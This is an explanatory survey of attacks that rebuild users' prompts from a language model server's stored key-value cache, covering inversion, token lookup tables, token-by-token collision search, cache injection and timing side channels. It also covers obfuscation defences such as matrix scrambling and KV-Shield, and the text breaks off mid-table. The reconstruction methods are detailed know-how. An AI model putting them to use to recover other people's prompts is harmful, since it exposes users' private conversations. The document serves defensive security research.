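# Defending the KV cache against prompt reconstruction: obfuscation schemes and their cost in accuracy and latency

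## What is the KV cache, and who might read it?

A key-value (KV) cache stores vectors that a large language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) it has processed. The model needs these vectors each time it produces another token, and storing them saves the server from recomputing them. The server therefore holds a numerical trace of the user's prompt, sometimes for hours. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who has the cached vectors and the model's weights can turn the vectors back into text.

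Several research groups have proposed obfuscating the cache by scrambling it with secret, reversible matrix operations. They say this protects privacy with almost no loss of speed or accuracy. But obfuscation schemes lack the security proof and standard assumptions behind an ordinary cipher, so their safety depends heavily on what the attacker can see and do.

### Queries, keys and values

A model's vocabulary typically contains around 100,000 tokens. The model replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32. Each layer contains an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

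For the token at position $i$, the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three matrices of learned weights and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token up to and including position $i$. A large dot product marks a token as relevant to the present one. The layer rescales these scores so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights in an average of the values:

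$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key.

Language models generate text one token at a time, and each new token requires an attention calculation over all the earlier ones. The earlier keys and values do not change, because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server computes them once and stores them. It discards old queries because later tokens do not need them.

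The same rule determines when two cache entries are identical. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do you do?", where the two occurrences of "do" produce different entries because different words precede them. "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging" produce identical entries for their first two words. The first layer's value vectors are an exception because no attention step has yet mixed the tokens. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the models it studies, each of these vectors depends only on its own token, so anyone with the public weights can calculate the vectors for the whole vocabulary in advance.

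Each layer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own short vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer, with 128 coordinates per vector. In older designs, every query head had its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each set, so a layer stores only 8 sets and the cache is a quarter of the size it would be if every query head had its own.

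Rotary position embedding (RoPE) makes the dot product of a query and a key depend on how far apart their tokens are. The model groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the rotations partly cancel, so the dot product depends on position only through $m - n$. The model does not rotate values. If an obfuscation scheme applies a secret operation to the keys, that operation must be compatible with these rotations, or it will corrupt the attention scores.

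Serving software usually splits a conversation's cache into blocks rather than storing it as one long array. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, puts 16 consecutive tokens in each block by default and places the blocks wherever memory is free. Within one head of one layer, a block's keys form a matrix with 16 rows, one per token, and its values form another. In Llama-3.1-8B, each matrix has 128 columns. KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose, scrambles such matrices.

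### Why the cache leaves the GPU

For each token, Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value in each of 8 heads in each of 32 layers. In 32-bit precision, where a number takes 4 bytes, that makes

$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 4 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ KiB per token.}$$

The figure is 128 KiB in 16-bit precision, which is more common on servers. *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to three other models, all with 128 coordinates per head. Their figures differ mostly because the models store different numbers of heads.

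| Model | Layers | Key-value heads | Per token, 32-bit | Per token, 16-bit | 1,000 tokens, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 32 | 1 MiB | 512 KiB | 500 MiB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 256 KiB | 128 KiB | 125 MiB |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 4 | 112 KiB | 56 KiB | 55 MiB |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 28 | 2 | 56 KiB | 28 KiB | 27 MiB |

A 16-token block of the KV cache in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 64 KiB at 16-bit precision, close to the 62.5 KB page that *LMCache* (Liu, Yao et al., 2025) reports for vLLM with this model.

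Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to 131,072 tokens. The KV cache for a prompt of that length takes up 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights. An 80 GB GPU that already holds the weights has room for three caches of that size.

An operator may keep a cache after the answer is complete so that the server can reuse it. When a user sends the tenth message of a chat, or when many requests begin with the same long document, a stored cache saves the server from processing the same opening text again. Caches also have to be sent between machines when some GPUs process prompts and others generate the answers. LMCache, an open-source library built by Liu and colleagues, supports both practices. It copies caches from the GPU to the host computer's memory, a local disk, a remote disk or a networked database. Among users who had switched on its usage tracker, the volume of cache that did not fit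 in GPU memory grew markedly over five weeks. Those users had installed a tool for offloading caches, so the figures are weak evidence about model serving in general.

The products hardware makers sell are better evidence. NVIDIA describes four tiers through which a cache moves: the GPU's own memory, the host's memory, local solid-state drives, and shared network storage. In January 2026, it announced a product for the gap between the last two tiers (NVIDIA, 2026). The product, now called CMX, is flash storage attached over Ethernet that gives a group of server racks petabytes of cache space.

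Commercial services also keep caches. According to OpenAI's documentation, its prompt cache stores key and value tensors, "not the tokens themselves", for at least 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models and up to 24 hours on some earlier ones. The extended setting on Azure moves the tensors to storage near the GPU when memory is full, according to Microsoft's *prompt caching* page.

### Who can read the stored copies

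Shared storage has the most potential readers. Cao (2026), in *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache*, lists three ways the cache could be exposed there, namely a misconfigured access policy, a disk snapshot, and a storage administrator outside the team that runs the model. One store may hold many customers' caches, and anyone who can read the store can read all of them. LMCache added optional encryption for this storage in August 2026, but the copies in host memory and on the GPU remain in plaintext. OpenAI also refers to "encrypted key/value tensors" in its storage. Luo and colleagues' statement that services almost always keep the cache in plaintext therefore no longer holds everywhere.

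The company that runs the machines has wider access than a storage administrator. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, consider a privileged administrator at an outsourced model service who wants user data for training and can inspect the host's memory or read GPU memory directly. They also show how a flaw in the serving software can expose one customer's cache to another. Using a known vulnerability in older versions of vLLM, they replaced the function that looks up which cache blocks belong to a request, so it always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, both received a reply addressed to Alice.

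On a phone or a shared workstation, another program might read the cache. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed that some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination did not clear their local memory, a small, fast store on the chip, between programs. An attacker could read the leftover data with fewer than ten lines of GPU code. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB per GPU invocation, or 181 MB over one query to a seven-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA confirmed that the flaw did not affect its devices.

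In the original LeftoverLocals demonstration, Trail of Bits recovered a model's answer by capturing the vector of about 4 KB that enters the output layer and repeating the final multiplication with the public weights. Yang and colleagues describe the attack as an interception of the KV cache, and *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) repeats the description, although the demonstration did not use the cache. In principle, the same flaw would also expose any keys and values that a GPU program leaves in local memory. Yang and colleagues report replicating the attack on a Xiaomi 12 phone, but they give no figures for how much text they recovered.

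### Trusted hardware and its limits

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. Recent versions protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips extend the protection to the GPU. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building confidential inference services on TEEs. If a provider kept everything inside a TEE, including the cache, obfuscation would add little protection.

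On small devices, the cache does not fit in trusted memory. Yang and colleagues list four mobile chips and development boards with between 15 and 32 MiB of it, while the cache for a 1,000-token conversation with LLaMA2-7B takes about 1 GiB at the 32-bit precision they use. Code inside the trusted environment also cannot use the GPU. Their scheme, KV-Shield, therefore keeps only the secret and a small calculation inside, and leaves the cache and most of the computation outside.

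Capacity is less of an obstacle in a data centre, because a protected virtual machine can have a lot of memory, but moving the data is harder. Data sent from a protected virtual machine to a GPU first passes through shared memory outside the trusted boundary, as *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) identifies this link, rather than GPU computation, as the main bottleneck in confidential serving on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Throughput fell by 13–27%, and restoring a stored cache took twice as long. Disks and storage pools are also outside the trusted boundary.

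For these reasons, Luo and colleagues argue, high-throughput services deliberately place the cache in ordinary memory or storage. They cite only one research system in support, so it is hard to know how common this is. Services can also avoid it, at least when the cache fits on the GPU. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran inference entirely within H100 GPUs in confidential mode and measured a 4–8% loss of throughput, which shrank with larger batches and inputs. Even then, the cache may be exposed, because some confidential GPUs do not encrypt their main memory, as *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* notes.

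### The attacker that the schemes assume

Luo and colleagues treat the service provider itself as the adversary. They assume it has the stored cache and the model's weights but cannot observe the values inside the GPU during a calculation. Access to the weights is a reasonable assumption because the provider may own the model, or the model may be public and identifiable from its behaviour. The restriction on runtime values is essential because the prompt must exist in readable form somewhere for the model to process it, and an attacker who could read it there would not need the cache. Obfuscating the cache therefore makes sense only when something else already protects the prompt and the computation. Yang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, a malicious program that can read the GPU's local memory but not the main GPU memory, which holds the model's inputs and outputs.

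Against these attackers the defender holds secret matrices, mostly of two kinds. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it reorders the rows or columns of another matrix and changes nothing more:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & c \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} c & a & b \end{pmatrix}$$

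An orthogonal matrix $M$ satisfies $MM^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so multiplying by its transpose undoes multiplication by $M$. It rotates or reflects vectors, which preserves their lengths, the angles between them, and hence their dot products. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, but most orthogonal matrices also mix the coordinates, so the original numbers no longer appear in the result.

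Yi and colleagues allow the attacker one more ability: to submit its own prompts and study the protected blocks they produce. This is a chosen-input attack, or what cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack. The ability is easy to get, because an operator who can read a pool of offloaded caches can also send requests to the service like any customer. The attacker still lacks the secret matrices, the victim's text, and any weights the defender has modified by multiplying in a secret.

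An attacker can apply what it learns from its own prompts to a victim's cache only if both pass through the same secret matrices. The period during which a defence reuses the same matrices is a secret epoch. Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker and victim share an epoch, but they don't measure how often this happens in real deployments. The assumption that an attacker can choose inputs is standard in cryptography, where experts expect any modern cipher to withstand such attacks under a single key.

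### Timing attacks are a different problem

Other research studies attackers who never see the cache. Servers save computation by sharing cache entries between requests that begin with the same tokens. A customer can therefore send a guess at someone else's prompt and observe whether the server had already processed it, usually because the answer starts sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) was an early report of this channel. The PromptPeek attack of Wu and colleagues instead used the order in which requests were served, because SGLang, another serving engine, gave priority to waiting requests with the longest match in the cache. They reconstructed other users' prompts from a Llama2-13B server by extending a guess one token at a time, with an average success rate of 95% even without background knowledge.

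The channel also exists in commercial services. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache among all customers. Some services report the number of cached tokens in every response, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used that count and found that one account could detect another's cached prompts on 12 of the 28 model labels examined at OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models.

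Luo and colleagues play down such attacks, arguing that an attacker would have to guess a whole block of 16 tokens at once, from a vocabulary of 100,000. That is true if the attacker guesses blindly and the cache matches block by block. However, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that SGLang's cache matches prefixes more finely. An attacker who knows a prompt's template may also be missing only a few words in a block.

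The simplest defence is to stop customers from sharing caches, but this slows responses. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group that built PromptPeek, reports that without sharing, the wait for the first token could grow up to 14-fold on a 10,000-token input. The group's own system shares only the parts of a prompt that a detector does not mark as sensitive. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), works on the same principle and reached up to 2.66 times the throughput of full isolation between users. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates only prefixes whose pattern of reuse looks suspicious. The system in *Governing the KV Cache* mixes a secret value into the keys the server uses to look up cache entries, and *Mirage* (2026) leaves sharing in place but disguises response times once it detects probing.

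These defenses all control which requests can match a stored entry, or what a customer can observe when one does. They leave the stored bytes unchanged, so a storage administrator can read them as easily as before. Scrambling the bytes makes them harder to read, but if the server shares scrambled entries between customers, a request that matches one still gets its answer sooner.

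## How is a prompt rebuilt from an unprotected cache?

Luo and colleagues tested three ways to reconstruct text from an unprotected cache. Inversion undoes the multiplication that produced a key or value. In a collision attack, the attacker guesses a token, computes the cache entry it would produce, and compares that entry with the stolen one. In an injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a model and instructs the model to repeat the content. Each attack relies on a different property of the cache, so a defence that stops one may still fail against another.

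The experiments used seven models with one to eight billion parameters and 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The attacker had the cache of one layer (the first, middle or last) for inversion and collision, and of every layer for injection.

Two scores measure how closely the recovered text matches the original. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has $\ell$ words, the original has $n$ and the reconstruction has $m$, then

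$$R = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad P = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

"My password is tulip" and "My password is orchid" share three of their four words, so the reconstruction scores 0.75 on word overlap even though the attacker got the password wrong. BERTScore compares meaning. A language model represents the words of both texts as vectors, and the score averages the similarity between each word and its closest match in the other text, so synonyms also raise the score. A perfect copy scores 1, and failed reconstructions in these experiments mostly scored below 0.1.

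The table gives BERTScores. In the last two rows, the attacker's weights differ from the target model's. "Calibrated" collision uses a matching threshold that the attacker tuned on known text.

| Model under attack | Inversion, first layer | Injection, all layers | Collision, first / middle / last | Calibrated collision, first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.449 / 0.769 / 0.611 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
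| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.544 | 0.877 / 0.791 / 0.894 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.055 | 0.540 | 0.782 / 0.668 / 0.820 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.071 | 0.616 | 0.873 / 0.652 / 0.764 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.229 | 0.422 | 0.918 / 0.552 / 0.783 | 1.000 / 0.983 / 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, attacker has the original | 0.083 | 0.610 | 0.642 / 0.492 / 0.635 | 0.894 / 0.258 / 0.762 |
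| LLaMA2-7B, attacker has LLaMA-7B | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.058 / 0.070 / 0.069 | 0.075 / 0.062 / 0.060 |

### Undoing the projection

Let $x$ be the vector that enters the layer and $R_i$ the RoPE rotation for position $i$. An attacker who knows the weight matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ can work back to $x$ from either the value or the key:

$$x = v_i\,(W_v^\top)^{-1}, \qquad x = k_i\,R_i^{-1}\,(W_k^\top)^{-1}$$

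In the first layer, $x$ represents a single token, so the attacker only has to find the closest match in the vocabulary. In later layers, $x$ also contains information from earlier tokens and matches no vocabulary entry. Inversion scored about 0.1 or less on the middle and last layers of every model.

The inverse also exists only if the multiplication loses no information. LLaMA-7B stores 32 heads of 128 coordinates each, so a token's values contain 4,096 numbers, as many as $x$. Llama-3.1-8B stores only 8 heads, so the attacker has 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns, and infinitely many vectors satisfy them.

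Llama-3.2-1B is an exception, because inversion succeeded even though the model also uses grouped-query attention. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a projection whose rank is high relative to the size of its input. But that projection turns 2,048 numbers into 512, the same four-to-one ratio as in Llama-3.1-8B, so the ratio alone cannot explain the difference.

### Looking tokens up in a table

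The first layer of newer models can still leak the prompt even though inversion fails on them. Inversion treats the input as an arbitrary vector, but the first layer's input is always one of about 128,000 vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. For example, if a layer added pairs of numbers, a sum of 5 could come from infinitely many pairs. But if the vocabulary held only (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 4), whose sums are 3, 5 and 6, a 5 could only come from (3, 2).

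An attacker can therefore compute the first-layer value of every token in advance and look up the stolen ones. Yi and colleagues define the table's entry for token $t$ by a formula equivalent to

$$v(t) = N(E[t])\,W_v^\top + \beta$$

where $E[t]$ is the vector that the model assigns to the token, $N$ is the rescaling that the layer applies to its input, and $\beta$ is a constant that many models omit. Every term comes from the public weights. Neither the surrounding words nor the token's position affects a first-layer value, so the formula needs only the token itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, a table for one head takes up about 33 MB at 16-bit precision.

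Yi and colleagues used this lookup late in their attack on KV-Cloak, after they had undone the scrambling. It identified every token in the blocks they tested, across 3,000 real prompts and eleven models, most of which use grouped-query attention. A single head with 64 coordinates was enough to identify the tokens. An unprotected cache needs no unscrambling, and its rows are already in the order of the text.

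The same approach works for first-layer keys if the attacker first reverses the rotation. Some older designs, such as GPT-2, add a position vector to each token before the first layer, so the attacker would need a separate table for each position. A table doesn't work for deeper layers, because a token's cache entry there depends on every token before it, so the table would need a row for every possible beginning of a prompt.

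### Guessing one token at a time

Collision gets around this by building the context as it goes. The attacker starts with the first token, runs candidates through a local copy of the model, and keeps the one whose cache entry lies closest to the stolen entry. With that token fixed, the attacker repeats the search for the second token, then the third. At position $i$, the attacker looks for

$$t_i^* = \arg\min_{t}\; \bigl\lVert K_i^{\text{stolen}} - K_i^{\text{local}}(t \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \bigr\rVert$$

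The method works at any layer without inverting anything. Because each cache entry depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt takes at most $128{,}000 \times 50$, or 6.4 million, trials, rather than the $128{,}000^{50}$ needed to try every possible wording.

In practice the attacker needs to try far fewer tokens, because a language model can suggest which are likely to come next. Luo and colleagues tried candidates in batches of 256, most probable first, and stopped when one candidate's distance from the cached values was more than three standard deviations below its batch's average. On Llama-3.2-1B this took an average of 5.06 seconds per layer. Searching only the most probable eighth of the vocabulary cut the time to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the accuracy.

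Stopping early also causes errors. A wrong token passes the three-deviation test about 0.13% of the time, so if the right token is the 64th one tested, the chance that all 63 wrong ones before it fail is about 92%. A single mistake gives the attacker the wrong context for the rest of the prompt. This is why uncalibrated collision scored only 0.449 to 0.918 on models whose weights the attacker had.

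Calibration largely removes the problem. Through a chosen-input attack, the attacker learns how far right and wrong tokens typically lie from the target. For a threshold $\tau$ and a right token in position $r$ of the queue, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid r) = P(d_{\text{wrong}} > \tau)^{\,r-1} \times P(d_{\text{right}} < \tau)$$

and the attacker picks the $\tau$ that maximises it. With $r$ set to 8, the scores rose to at least 0.983 at every layer of the five models. Results on Llama-3.2-1B were equally good for two other datasets, one of instructions and one of school mathematics problems.

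In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) independently showed that the method works on hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next and from which each layer computes its keys and values. They recovered at least 99.7% of 1,000 prompts perfectly at each of six depths in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had at most 50 tokens and took about two minutes to recover. The few errors mostly involved line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, which led the search to accept a wrong token before it reached the right one.

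### Why the right guess stands out

Collision would fail if different prompts often produced the same cache entries. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they almost never do. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the hidden states at their last tokens is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is smooth in a strong sense. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is easy to construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights keep the prompts apart with probability one. The paper also proves that this remains true after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

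The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this in practice by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same hidden state. Keys and values are projections of hidden states into fewer dimensions. A projection could map two different states to the same point, but a typical one keeps a finite list of points distinct, for the same reason that the first-layer table works.

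Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, also recovers tokens from left to right, but it uses gradients to choose candidates. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to four bits. SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. The researchers name a leaked KV cache as a natural source of these states, but they did not test SIPIT on keys and values.

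They also prove that recovery still succeeds if the disturbance to each state is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Ordinary rounding differences between GPUs fall well within this margin, and noise that a defender adds on purpose can too. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, recovered 79.5% of tokens after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the states.

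### Deeper layers and larger models

Luo and colleagues tested no model above eight billion parameters, but attacks on hidden states have been tested on larger ones. Qu and colleagues studied services that split a model's layers among several machines, each of which receives hidden states from the one before. On Llama-65B, their attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews from the states sent to the last of four machines, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

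Some attacks do become less accurate at deeper layers. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the input vectors together until they reproduced the observed states, then converted them into tokens. On short prompts to a 32-layer Llama-2 model, the token overlap between the original and the reconstruction, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 88 at layer 2, 69 at layer 16, 75 at layer 24 and 56 at the last layer. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also found that prompts were easier to recover from early layers. The near-perfect results of Thomas and colleagues at layer 26 suggest that deep layers still contain the information and that these methods fail to extract all of it. Dong and colleagues still recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an overlap of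 87.

Partial recovery can still reveal the sensitive parts of a prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) exactly recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2, depending on how widely the method searched. The method recovered content words almost perfectly, and its errors were mostly common function words. An attacker can also tell where a reconstruction went wrong without seeing the original prompt, because the recomputed states stop matching the stolen ones after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction.

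### When the attacker has the wrong weights

Many services run a fine-tuned version of a public model, so the attacker may know only the public model. Luo and colleagues tested this case with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from its R1 reasoning model. Calibrated collision scored 0.894 on the first layer, 0.258 on the middle layer and 0.762 on the last. Elsewhere in the paper they report 0.885, 0.251 and 0.829 for what appears to be the same test, so the scores are approximate, especially the last.

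In the middle layer, the calibrated threshold scored lower than the plain three-deviation rule, which scored 0.492. The calibrated threshold assumed that the right token would be the eighth candidate tested, but Luo and colleagues infer that it was typically beyond the 128th. A threshold set for a few candidates lets through too many wrong tokens when there are many more to test. The middle layer's low score still offers little protection, because the collision attack needs only one layer and an attacker with the full cache can choose the first.

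Qu and colleagues found something similar at a larger scale when they attacked Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned Llama, knowing the original weights and only part of the changes made by fine-tuning. They recovered 85.4% of the tokens by estimating the missing changes along with the prompt.

The collision attack fails completely when the local model's weights are unrelated to the target's. With LLaMA-7B as the local model, no score against LLaMA2-7B exceeded 0.075. The two models have nearly the same architecture, though Luo and colleagues describe this as an architectural mismatch. The weights differ because Meta trained the models separately.

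Keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent reconstruction either. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model to translate hidden states into text, using examples collected by querying the target model. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it reached a token overlap of 81.6, close to the scores of their attacks that used the weights. The attacker needs training text that resembles the victim's. Nobody seems to have tried this method on plain keys and values, but they are computed from the same hidden states.

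### Asking the model to repeat the cache

A stolen cache contains no queries, so a model cannot resume from it alone. For the injection attack, Luo and colleagues appended the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The new tokens produce queries that attend to the stolen keys and values, and the model responds as if it had processed the prompt. The attack takes a single run of the model and no search, but it requires the cache of every layer.

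Excluding the unrelated model, injection averaged a BERTScore of 0.58 and a ROUGE-L of 0.42. Fine-tuning made almost no difference. Scores depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. On LLaMA-7B, switching to "Repeat what I said." reduced the BERTScore from 0.765 to 0.557. Luo and colleagues tried only four instructions, so an attacker who tried more could probably do better.

Injection may also work when parts of the cache are missing. Some servers save memory by discarding entries that seem unimportant, which disrupts collision, but Luo and colleagues argue that the remaining entries preserve the gist. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) gives some support for this. In a small test, a person's family name appeared only in the text before the cached segment, yet a model answering questions from that segment's cache sometimes produced the name. Deleting the entries for sensitive words therefore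 doesn't reliably remove the information.

Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that each token updates. This state can also leak private information. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted private facts from a small, noisy sample of it, even after the conversation had moved on to other matters, but they did not rebuild the text. Word-for-word recovery is easier from a KV cache, which, unlike a recurrent state, has a separate entry for each token that the attacker can check.

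### What a defence has to remove

These attacks rely on the following properties of a plain cache:

- Public weights determine how a token's vector becomes a key or value. Inversion and the first-layer table need nothing else.
- An attacker can predict the entry for a guessed token and check it against the cache. Changing the stored numbers does not prevent this if some recognisable quantity survives, such as the length of each vector.
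- The rows follow the order of the text, so the attacker can recover the prompt from left to right with only one unknown token at a time.
- An unmodified copy of the model can attend to the stored keys and values.
- Any single layer can be enough for collision, so one unprotected layer can expose the prompt.
- The same text produces nearly the same entries every time, so an attacker can learn from its own prompts. Luo and colleagues used this only to tune a threshold, but Yi and colleagues later used it to undo KV-Cloak's scrambling.

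## How can a cache be scrambled while attention still gives the right answer?

Attention uses a stored key only to take its dot product with a query. A server can therefore store altered keys if it also alters the queries so that every dot product stays the same. It can alter values in a similar way. Obfuscation schemes rely on these alterations, but RoPE rules out most of them for keys. If the server uses the same secret alteration from one block to the next, an attacker who can submit prompts can work it out.

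### Changes that cancel

Let $M_k$ be any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as a key has coordinates. The scheme multiplies every key by $M_k$ and every query by the transpose of its inverse:

$$k' = kM_k, \qquad q' = q\,(M_k^{-1})^\top$$

The two matrices cancel in the dot product:

$$q'k'^\top = q\,(M_k^{-1})^\top M_k^\top k^\top = q\,(M_k M_k^{-1})^\top k^\top = qk^\top$$

The query $q = (1, 2)$ and the key $k = (3, 1)$ have the dot product $3 + 2 = 5$. A 90-degree rotation turns them into $q' = (-2, 1)$ and $k' = (-1, 3)$, whose dot product is also $2 + 3 = 5$. The same rotation works for both the query and the key because a rotation matrix is orthogonal, so it equals the transpose of its inverse.

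The key's length also stays at $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, which still helps a collision attack. A matrix that stretches vectors changes the length. If $M_k$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, then $k' = (6, \tfrac12)$ and $q' = (\tfrac12, 4)$. Their product is still 5, but the key's length is now about 6.0.

For values, the scheme uses another invertible matrix, $M_v$. The attention weights are ordinary numbers, so the matrix comes out of the sum:

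$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j M_v) = \Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Bigr) M_v = o_i M_v$$

The layer then multiplies each head's result by another set of learned weights, the output projection $W_o$, and the model can undo $M_v$ there.

Each set of keys and values can have its own pair of matrices. Under grouped-query attention, query heads that share a set must also share the matching inverses (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025, *FPTQuant*). In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each set, so each inverse appears four times.

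FPTQuant is a quantization method, not a privacy scheme. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits and works badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, but a suitable matrix spreads the large values over many coordinates. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to compress keys and values to two bits. These researchers don't need to keep their matrices secret, but they have worked out in detail where a matrix can go without slowing the model down, and those places are the same for obfuscation.

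### Folding the secret into the weights

Multiplying every new vector by a secret matrix takes time. Operator fusion avoids this by doing the multiplication once, before the model starts. A value is $v = xW_v^\top$, where $x$ is the vector entering the layer, so $vM_v = x(W_v^\top M_v)$, and the defender can replace the old weights with new ones:

$$W_v' = M_v^\top W_v, \qquad W_o' = W_o\,(M_v^{-1})^\top$$

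In a model without RoPE, the same works for keys and queries:

$$W_k' = M_k^\top W_k, \qquad W_q' = M_k^{-1} W_q$$

The new weight matrices have the same shapes as the old ones, so the model produces scrambled vectors directly with the same amount of arithmetic as before. In *GaugeQuant*, another quantization method, Bento and Seabra (2026) fuse a rotation of the values in this way and note that it adds no runtime overhead. Some models also add a constant to each projected vector, and the defender has to transform that constant too.

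Fusion makes a stolen cache harder to use in an injection attack. The attacker's unmodified copy of the model computes queries without the compensating matrix, so those queries' dot products with the stored keys are generally wrong.

However, the fused weights must be kept secret, because anyone who has both $W_v'$ and $W_v$, which is public for an open model, can solve for $M_v$. Fusion also makes the secret awkward to change. New matrices require new weights, and queries from the new weights do not match keys stored under the old ones. The server would have to convert or discard its stored caches whenever the secret changes.

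### KV-Shield

KV-Shield, which Yang and colleagues designed for phones and other small devices, was the first scheme of this kind for the KV cache. Its secret is a permutation matrix $P$ for each layer, which stays inside the TEE. It works as follows:

1. When the model starts, code in the TEE reorders the columns of the query, key and value weights.
2. The GPU multiplies each layer's input by the reordered weights. It obtains $qP$, $kP$ and $vP$, and adds the last two to the cache.
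3. The GPU computes attention on the reordered vectors. The permutation cancels in the scores but remains in the result, which is $oP$.
4. The GPU sends this result to the TEE, which multiplies it by $P^\top$ and so restores the original order.

The equations assume a single attention head. In a model with several heads, the permutation would have to keep each head's coordinates together, because moving a coordinate from one head to another changes the scores of both.

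Yang and colleagues timed the two operations that run in the TEE. They used an emulated TEE with 16 MB of memory on an Intel laptop processor and implemented the permutation with simple loops. The times are for one layer.

| Model dimension | Permuting the weights | Restoring one attention result |
|---|---|---|
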